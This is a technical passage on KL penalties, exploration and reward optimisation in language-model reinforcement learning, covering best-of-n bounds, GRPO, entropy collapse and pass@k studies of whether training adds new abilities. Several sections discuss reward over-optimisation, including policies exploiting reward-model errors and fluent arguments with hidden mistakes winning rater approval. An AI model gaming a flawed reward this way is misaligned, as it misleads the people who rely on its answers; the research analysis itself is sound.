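A simpler way to get more reward is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n outputs from the reference and keeping the one that scores highest, without changing the model's weights. The selected outputs still follow a new distribution, so we can measure how far it is from the reference.

Rank the reference's outputs by reward, and let u be the fraction of them that a given output beats. If there are no ties and each output is individually very unlikely, taking the best of n multiplies an output's probability by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n. The result is

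log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried in their over-optimisation experiments.

Many papers treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even with unlimited samples, best-of-n can only choose the better output every time, and that policy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The expression keeps growing with n, so it greatly overstates the distance once n is large enough for the best output to turn up repeatedly. Mroueh (2024) proved the bound under more realistic conditions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, including rewards that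 give several outputs the same score.

Best-of-n can multiply a solution's probability by at most n, so best-of-1,000 could raise a one-in-a-trillion solution to one in a billion at most. Its low KL divergence partly reflects how little it can change. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of the extra divergence was useful, because reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak on their gold reward model. They advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise. A policy can drift without affecting reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

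Mroueh also asks how much reward a given divergence could bring under any method. Suppose extreme rewards among the reference's outputs are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then the average reward can rise by at most

σ · √(2 · KL).

Ten nats of divergence from the reference can bring at most 4.5σ of improvement, and doubling that takes forty nats. No algorithm can exceed this limit, but larger gains are possible if the reference has heavier tails, meaning that its outputs are occasionally far better than its average. Such a reference is desirable for discovery only if the extreme rewards are real. If they are mistakes, the policy can exploit them with just as little divergence.

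### How much of the divergence is style?

A policy can move far from its reference without producing new ideas. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the same context. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Across the three pairs of models they compared, 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of those were polite openings, connectives such as "However", or the beginnings of refusals and reminders. The facts were mostly in tokens that the base model would also have chosen.

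Ranks don't translate directly into nats, but stylistic words can add a lot of KL divergence. If the base model begins an answer with "Thank" 1% of the time and the aligned model always does, that one word adds 4.6 nats. Twenty choices like it would add 92 nats, more than three times as much as the one-in-a-trillion solution.

Lin and colleagues, however, measured the shift from the base model, and two of their three aligned models had received only supervised fine-tuning. If the penalty instead measures distance from an SFT model that already writes like an assistant, the policy incurs no penalty for most of that style.

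Whether changes in style leave less room for changes in substance also depends on how a project controls the divergence. With a fixed β, they need not. Suppose the reward is a style score plus a correctness score, and style and solution are independent under the reference. The best policy then splits into one factor for style and one for the solution, so rewarding a polite opening doesn't change how much reward a proof needs. But some projects limit the total divergence, and then every nat used on style is unavailable for anything else. Mroueh shows that the best policy under such a limit has the same form, with β replaced by a number that depends on the limit. A rare solution then needs a larger reward to become likely when there are many other ways to gain reward.

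A tight KL limit may also favour crude changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and related methods, found that smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Writing longer answers is an easy way to win comparisons and requires no new knowledge.

The evidence from reasoning models is different. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by RLVR, using text the trained versions had written. One version's predictions were nearly the same as the base model's at more than 98% of token positions. For another, trained without a KL penalty and with looser limits on each update, the figure was above 83%. The changes were largest near the start of answers, where a model chooses its approach, and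 rose again slightly near the end, where formatting matters.

Those few changes had a large effect. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains in accuracy. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on maths. The models trained by reinforcement learning ended up closer to their starting point in KL and mainly changed logical words such as "But" and "So", while the fine-tuned models also changed many tokens irrelevant to the task. The worry that style uses up the budget is therefore more justified for chat models than for models trained against a checker.

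### When the reward comes from preferences

With human preferences, we can restate the price as a win rate, because a lead in Bradley-Terry reward is the logarithm of the odds of winning. If a project uses those rewards without rescaling them, a one-in-a-trillion solution breaks even when its odds of beating an ordinary answer are

10^(12β) to 1.

With β at 0.01, the solution would have to win only 57% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, it would have to win 94%, which is plausible for an obviously better answer. With β at 0.5, its odds of winning would have to be a million to one, which no realistic number of human comparisons could establish.

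A fitted model can still produce odds that extreme. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if one answer wins every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best with an infinite gap in reward, which overrides the penalty at any β. This can happen by chance in a small dataset. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time and the data contain only three comparisons, there is a 51% chance that it wins all three. DPO is especially vulnerable because it has no separate reward model. Reward models tend to underfit such data, which keeps their scores finite, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this unintended effect helps explain why ordinary RLHF is more robust.

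Their alternative, IPO, uses an answer's average chance of winning as its reward. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty still constrains the policy, but the bound also limits the reward for a discovery. An ordinary answer beats other ordinary answers about half the time, so even a solution that everyone prefers gets only about 0.5 more reward. The threshold becomes exp(−1/(2β)), which is a reference probability of about 0.7% when β is 0.1, compared with 1 in 22,000 for a checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1. A bounded reward protects the policy from flukes in the data, but it also gives a solution that everyone prefers only slightly more reward than one that a large majority prefers.

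Even a large enough reward helps only if it is accurate for the rare output, which is the harder condition for preference-based training to meet. Raters will not have compared a solution that the model writes once in a trillion attempts, so the reward model has to extrapolate its score from other answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes how a reward model can learn only the distinctions present in its comparisons. If every rejected answer was obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or when to refuse, but nothing about subtle factual errors. A reward model trained on such data has little basis for telling a brilliant proof from a strange one. A program that checks each step of a proof doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't learn its standard from typical answers.

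Mroueh shows that if a reward model's scores are within ε of the true reward for every possible output, the improvement guaranteed for best-of-n falls by at most 2ε. That condition is hard to meet because it includes outputs no rater has seen. For reinforcement learning, Mroueh considers a reward model that overestimates more as the policy moves away from the reference. The limit on true improvement then falls by an amount that grows with the distance between the reference and the policy that would be best under the true reward.

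The reassuring result for light-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* also depends on the errors being independent of true quality, which the paper concedes is probably not true in practice. In one of its experiments, though, the penalty worked. The researchers searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly, and the highest-scoring one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2's chat model. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from that model and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. By the break-even formula, the string would be worth writing only if β were below about 0.002.

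A fluent argument with a hidden mistake is more dangerous than a string like that. The reference often produces plausible arguments, so the penalty hardly discourages them, and raters who miss the mistake will reward the argument.

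## Can training find a solution the reference almost never produces?

The formula for the best policy assumes the reward of every possible output is known. With β at 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a correct solution, the best policy puts practically all its probability on a correct solution, even one that the reference writes once in a million attempts. In training, an output's reward is known only after the policy has written that output, so the policy that training reaches can be far from the best one.

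### Sample, score, reinforce

Most reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy, which means that the policy learns from outputs it has just written. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a typical example. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and a checker scores them. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, give the formula for this comparison as

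advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

A weight update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch of answers.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on that prompt, pulling the policy back towards the reference. The advantages are also zero if all eight answers are correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, filtered out both kinds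 of prompt.

The policy therefore learns most from problems it sometimes solves. If it succeeds half the time, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups do, and at one in a million, about eight groups in a million do. Preference training gets a signal more often, because a rater can choose between two wrong answers, but the choice only shows which of two ordinary answers is better.

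### A one-in-a-million solution

Imagine a run that returns to the same hard problem 2,000 times and samples eight answers each time, for 16,000 attempts in all. If the policy writes the solution with a probability of 10^-6, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^16,000 ≈ 1.6%.

In the other 98.4% of such runs, the solution has no influence on training, however strongly the best policy would favour it. A run would need about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of producing it at least once.

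Real runs often make far fewer than 16,000 attempts at each problem. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, generating eight answers to each of 512 problems per step. Their training set had about 8,000 problems, so each problem got roughly 51 answers in total. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand probability on each attempt would have had only a 5% chance of appearing.

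A single success may not be enough either. If the update that follows it multiplies the solution's probability by ten, the policy still needs about 100,000 more attempts, on average, to write it again. Updates on other problems may lower that probability in the meantime.

Some training code does not optimize the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines common ways of programming the KL penalty. One of them puts the log-ratio of policy to reference directly into the loss. The gradient of that term averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so on average the penalty has no effect at any β. The version usually used in GRPO also has a biased gradient. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the right gradient, and Shah and colleagues found that models trained this way performed better, both on mathematics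 and on science questions outside the training data.

### How many samples does the search need?

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that sampling from the policy can fail badly even in a tiny problem. They studied online DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses, a rater chooses between them, and DPO refits the policy to all the choices so far. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with only two possible responses and a reference that rarely gives the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, every policy stays well short of the optimum for at least

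½ · exp( 1/(8β) )

rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

Lowering β makes rarer solutions worth finding, so the worst-case number of attempts grows, even though no particular solution becomes harder to sample. By the break-even formula, a reward of 1 can make a solution likely only if its reference probability is at least about exp(−1/β). Finding the rarest such solution by sampling from the reference takes about exp(1/β) attempts. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small values of β because the best policy can move far enough from the reference to include novel responses only when β is small.

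Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same assumption and ask what a cleverer algorithm could save. They measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) over all prompts and outputs.

C is roughly the number of outputs you must draw from the reference before one with a high reward appears. For the one-in-a-million solution, C is about a million. C is at most exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

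Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either check a sizeable share of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coefficient C, up to a limit exponential in 1/β. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from altered versions of the policy as well as from the reference. The bound applies to samples, not rewards, so good exploration can still greatly reduce how many of those samples must be scored, which matters when the scorer is an expert or a slow proof checker.

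Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows how. It describes each response by a list of numerical features and works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference, but asks for rewards only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. There are only so many such ways, so drawing more pairs barely increases the number of rewards it needs.
2. It fits a reward model to the results and uses it to filter new samples from the reference, keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β). It ignores the estimate where the first phase left too much uncertainty. After scoring the responses it keeps, it refits the model and repeats.

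The number of rewards depends on the number of features and on β, but not on C. The number of samples still grows in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires. So the algorithm would draw about a million responses to find the one-in-a-million solution, but send only a small fraction of them to the checker. The guarantee applies to a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer, so we shouldn't expect it to carry over unchanged to a full network.

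Searching for a solution one step at a time could also reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a proof has twenty steps and the reference gets each one right half the time, so it writes the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If a checker could confirm each step, finding the proof would take about two attempts per step, or forty in all. Foster and colleagues prove that a smaller saving is possible with rewards only for complete outputs. Their algorithm returns to saved partial outputs and learns which continuations are promising, working backwards from the last step. Its sample count depends on the coverage of single steps, which is 2 in this example, instead of the coverage of whole outputs, which is 2^20. The result needs a stronger assumption about the form of the best policy, and the algorithm's other requirements are high enough that Foster and colleagues call it a proof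 of concept.

### Why the search narrows during training

Cui and colleagues found that the policy usually samples less widely as training proceeds, although the examples so far have assumed otherwise. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. In every run, the average entropy of the next token fell sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance.

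Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve,

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a. Using only the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't noticeably change the curve.

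Entropy fell because training mostly promoted tokens the policy already favoured, as a pretrained model's confident choices tend to be correct. Cui and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that this kind of training lowers entropy. For example, if a policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, rewarding the common answer until it reaches 95% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, while rewarding the rare answer until it reaches 20% raises entropy to 0.50 nats. Rewarding a rare success would therefore widen the search again, but the policy seldom samples one.

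These runs used no KL penalty by default, so the penalty can't have caused the narrowing. Removing it therefore doesn't guarantee broad exploration.

Cui and colleagues don't think the predicted ceiling is a basic limit of reinforcement learning, and they note that different patterns have appeared in projects that used other models or data from outside the policy. Entropy is also a crude measure of exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds no consistent link between entropy and performance. With one method, a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy fell almost to zero early in training, but the model still solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test.

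Cui and colleagues propose two ways to slow the decline, both of which act only on the tokens most responsible for it. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for an open-source training library, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% across several benchmarks with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8% with plain GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, it scored 36.8% with KL-Cov and 21.8% with plain GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only about two points.

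Clip-Cov can also fail. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The answers grew until they hit the length limit, so almost all of them failed, and most updates then had no differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that Clip-Cov slows some collapses without preventing them. It also describes runs in which low entropy was useful because the policy was settling on better answers.

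The limits on each update also affect exploration. With an upper limit of 20% on the relative increase in a token's probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before the limit applies, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, even when rewards are random, the upper limit tends to reduce entropy and the lower limit tends to increase it. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, adjusting the two limits kept entropy from collapsing.

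### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

Slowing the loss of entropy keeps old options available, but it doesn't direct the policy towards new ones. Optimism, an older idea in reinforcement learning, encourages exploration by assuming that an uncertain option is as good as the evidence allows, then trying it. If the option turns out to be bad, the failure still provides useful information.

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, applies optimism to preference learning. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference writes another, and a rater picks the better one. The next policy minimises the usual DPO loss plus a small multiple of

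the sum of log π(y) over the responses y that the reference wrote.

This extra term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference, so some probability moves to less typical ones. If those lose their comparisons, the DPO loss lowers their probability again.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the policies under consideration, and does not grow exponentially with 1/β. In the problem with two responses, sampling each with equal probability covers both, no matter how rarely the reference gives the better one. But the theorem assumes that training finds the true minimum of the XPO objective, and finding it probably gets harder as β falls.

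XPO's gains in experiments were modest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for three rounds with XPO won 29.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the win rates were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can move these win rates by 3 or 4 points, so both gains could be noise.

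*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method called SELM. It divides a preference dataset into three parts and uses one per round. The model writes a new response to each prompt, and a small ranking model compares it with the two responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three form a new training pair. Training then combines DPO with an optimistic bonus, and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round.

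SELM raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of its two starting models by 16.2 and 11.8 points. These gains include the effect of ordinary preference training, but Zhang and colleagues report that SELM also beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons. Their results and those of Xie and colleagues show that optimism can make a better assistant, but neither group tested whether it can find solutions that the reference almost never writes.

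### Changing the penalty

Deng and colleagues blame the reverse KL penalty for keeping models inside the range of their base model. Their method, RAPO, modifies GRPO by replacing reverse KL with forward KL, which adds almost no penalty for rare new outputs, and by adding an entropy bonus. It also flattens the reference distribution wherever rewards are low, by raising each probability to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaling. In one version, the power for a wrong answer is 0.45, which turns a 90/10 split into about 73/27. After each outer round of training, the current policy becomes the new reference.

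The test problems came from two years of the AIME, and the trained models were allowed 1,024 attempts at each. The "missed" columns cover only problems that the base model failed to solve in 2,048 attempts.

| Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1024 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 2024, missed | 2025, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.7% | 64.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 74.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
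| RAPO without flattening | 68.8% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| RAPO | 80.9% | 71.4% | 35.0% | 47.9% |

Full RAPO did better than GRPO in all four columns, but the results are noisy. Each year has only about 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points, and RAPO without flattening had the worst score on one year and the best on the other. The base model's zeros are also partly due to how the problems were selected. A problem that it solves on average once in 2,000 attempts has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 2,048, and the model would then have a 40% chance of solving it in 1,024 new attempts.

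The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty's direction either, because RAPO also changes the entropy bonus and the reference. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so a reward of 1 offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of reverse KL. It therefore seems more likely that GRPO missed solutions because it failed to sample them than because the penalty kept it close to the reference. GRPO also solved some of the problems in the "missed" columns while using reverse KL.

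Huang and colleagues change the penalty for a different purpose. They noticed that GRPO gradually removes unlikely words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A plain entropy bonus didn't help. It made irrelevant words more likely too, and training collapsed even sooner than without the bonus.

Their method, Lp-Reg, is designed to distinguish the two kinds of word. At each position, it discards tokens with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token and rescales the others. A forward KL penalty then pulls the policy toward this filtered copy of itself. The penalty applies only when a sampled token is among the least likely in the batch, has passed the filter and belongs to an answer with a negative advantage. In effect, it stops a few failed answers from eliminating a plausible alternative.

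With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. Training of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 3,000 steps. But Lp-Reg only preserves existing options. If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, the filter removes every token below 1.8%, and an original idea might well begin with one of those.

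### Moving the reference

SELM and RAPO replace the reference during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) studied this technique by itself in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. Their "hard" update copies the policy's weights into the reference after a fixed number of steps. Their "soft" update blends the policy's weights into the reference's after every step.

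The effect on the optimum is easy to work out. If a round of training reaches its best policy, it multiplies each output's weight by exp(r/β). Making that policy the new reference and repeating the round multiplies the weight by the same factor again. After m rounds the result is

π_ref(y) · exp( m · r(y)/β ), rescaled to add up to 1,

which is the best policy for a single round with the coefficient β/m. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end where one round at β = 0.01 would. Resetting the reference removes much of the price of a rare solution, and it also removes the limit on total distance from the original model. It doesn't change the ratio between two equally rewarded solutions, and a solution that the policy never samples gains nothing from any number of resets.

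Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to reduce over-optimisation, not to find new solutions. On a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, moving the reference improved win rates by 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. The modified methods also scored higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness at the same KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 was the judge. All the training used fixed sets of preference pairs, so the gains can't have come from better search. Resetting the reference matters more for search in long runs of on-policy reinforcement learning, where each new reference comes from a policy that has learned from its own samples.

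### How easier problems can help with harder ones

The calculation for the one-in-a-million solution assumed that the solution's probability stays fixed until the policy first produces it. That is too pessimistic when the policy is also learning from other problems, because every update changes weights that all the problems share.

Suppose the solution needs three ideas, and the policy produces each one independently in 1% of attempts. Easier problems in the training set need only one of the ideas, so the policy sometimes solves them and is rewarded. If this training raises the probability of each idea to 10%, the probability of the full solution rises from 10^-6 to 10^-3. The policy would then produce the full solution about 16 times in 16,000 attempts, without any earlier reward on the hard problem. GRPO can then reinforce the solution directly.

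This only works if the easier problems require the same ideas and the policy carries them over. Once the policy always solves a problem, all the answers in a group get the same reward, so training has to move on to harder problems. Cui and colleagues matched the difficulty of their training data to the starting ability of each model family to keep training stable. They also found that training on prompts a model already answers well lowers its entropy the most. Too much training on easy problems could therefore remove an unusual idea that a harder problem needs.

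The lower bound from Foster and colleagues doesn't rule out learning from easier problems, because their worst case has only a single prompt with one hidden response. A mathematical problem that can be solved by combining known techniques in a new way is a much better target for training than one whose key idea appears nowhere else.

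## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond their base model?

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at the same problems before and after training. If the trained model solves problems that the original misses even in thousands of attempts, training has added something that extra sampling could not practically replace. If the original solves them too, given enough attempts, training has mostly made good answers more frequent. Nearly all the experiments use verifiable rewards, such as a correct final answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference rewards.

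Many researchers in this debate use "base model" for any model that reinforcement learning starts from, even one already trained on instructions or another model's reasoning. "Starting model" is a less misleading name for a model with that earlier training.

### Pass@k curves that cross

The best-known negative results come from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared pass@k before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

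Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested were public checkpoints from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, and the paper does not give the KL weight used to train them. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero and DAPO, which were trained without a KL penalty. Both models had a large lead over their base models at one attempt, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts.

For a cleaner comparison, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

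| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled, but by the end of training the model had lost the ability to solve the equivalent of about 43 test problems that the base model could solve. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's did not close this kind of gap, so reduced randomness is only part of the cause.

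This loss does not always occur. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of the trained models had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the same 821 problems. On MATH500, which is easier, all six did.

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one range of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved, and solved one that the base model had not.

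Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were among those with the lowest perplexity under the base model. But because perplexity is an average, a step that the base model would take once in 10,000 times raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%. An answer could therefore contain a new idea and still have low perplexity.

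The benchmarks did leave room for improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can teach a model solutions it would never have sampled, while reinforcement learning gets no signal from solutions the model doesn't sample.

### Counting gains and losses

A few hundred steps on mathematics may be too little training. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues for training much longer and on more kinds of task. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. In their view, the crossing curves are typical of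 specialised fields, such as mathematics, in which the starting model is already well trained.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of this in *The Invisible Leash?*. Four of the seven researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They gave each model 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at mathematics problems, up to 16,384 at logic puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 at other questions. With 8,192 attempts, a solution that a model produces on average once in about 2,700 attempts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

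They define empirical support by correct answers, so different lines of reasoning that reach the same answer count once. The 2026 version of their paper gives these counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a later checkpoint from the project:

| | Trained model finds it | Trained model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model finds it** | 2,388 (preserved) | 175 (lost) |
| **Starting model misses it** | 48 (gained) | 793 (out of reach for both) |

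Wu and colleagues calculate several measures from these counts. The support retention rate is the share of the starting model's solutions that the trained model still finds, 2,388/(2,388 + 175), or 93%. The net discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solutions that are new, 48/(2,388 + 48), or 2%. The harmonic mean of these two rates, called the support dynamic score, is only 0.04 because it is low whenever either rate is low. The net support change rate is gains minus losses, divided by the number of solutions that either model found, which comes to −5%.

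If training had changed nothing, chance would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains is good evidence of a net loss. But the 2% discovery rate understates the gains, because the starting model already solved most of the problems and left few to discover. Training recovered 5.7% of the 841 problems the starting model missed and lost 6.8% of the 2,563 it solved.

The counts for each subject give little support to the idea that mathematics is the special case. The trained model solved 9 of the 136 mathematics problems that the starting model had missed (6.6%). Outside mathematics it solved 39 of 705 (5.5%), and it lost a larger share of the problems that the starting model had solved. The comparison is a little unfair to ProRL, because the other benchmarks include factual questions, and practice at reasoning cannot teach a model facts it lacks. The trained model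 made real gains on some individual puzzles, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, but got worse at others, such as counting legs and working out family relationships.

On the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 28 problems (93.3%) and the first ProRL model solved 25 (83.3%). The other reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, kept 97–99% of their starting models' solutions but lost more than they gained. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which started out much weaker at mathematics, had the largest relative gains. After training, it could solve 83 new problems but could no longer solve 104 that it had solved before.

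### Building new procedures from known steps

When a trained model solves something new on these benchmarks, we rarely know what its pretraining data contained or which step was new, and we can't find out by sampling more attempts. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model has already seen and what is new.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model that already computes two functions to apply one to the output of the other. They found that it can, and treat the combination as a new skill. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe object that the experiment began with a large pretrained model, whose training data may have included similar combinations. The task also tests only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't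 reveal the procedure the model used.

Abdulsalam and colleagues instead trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented language with 20 letters. Its rules replace a letter with a longer string. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and applying it backwards is a contraction. They pretrained the model on random chains of single expansions and contractions. For reinforcement learning, they expanded one letter into a long word and gave a reward of 1 if the model worked back to that letter in the right format. The reward did not depend on whether each step was legal.

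Suppose the word is *ndiq*. Using primitive contractions, the model can replace *nd* with *q* to get *qiq*, then *iq* with *s* to get *qs*, and finally *qs* with *a*. A macro contraction merges successive steps, such as turning *nds* straight into *a*. A parallel contraction performs independent steps together, such as turning *ndiq* into *qs*. Pretraining contained neither shortcut.

The model had only 256 tokens for each answer. At Difficulty 1, a solution made of primitive steps fits within that limit. Each further level needs one more step, so from Difficulty 2 on the model has to find a shorter route. Training covered Difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to Difficulty 5.

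With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 63%, 19% and 6% of the problems at the first three levels and none at the last two. After GRPO training with a KL weight of 0.001, the trained model could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts. Each level had only 16 test problems, but the pretrained model failed all of its more than 32,000 attempts at the last two levels, which puts its average success rate there below about one in 10,000.

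The shortcuts took a long time to appear. At first, training mainly made the primitive steps more reliable. Macro contractions began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros it had found earlier.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same prompts, number of samples and KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, then levelled off and fell behind. A lack of exploration can't explain this, because the model still tried many shortcuts, though most were illegal rewrites.

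The two methods treat an illegal step in a successful answer differently. Rejection fine-tuning copies the whole answer, including the bad step. GRPO also learns from the failures. For any feature of an answer, such as a particular rewrite, the direction of its update depends on

(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature).

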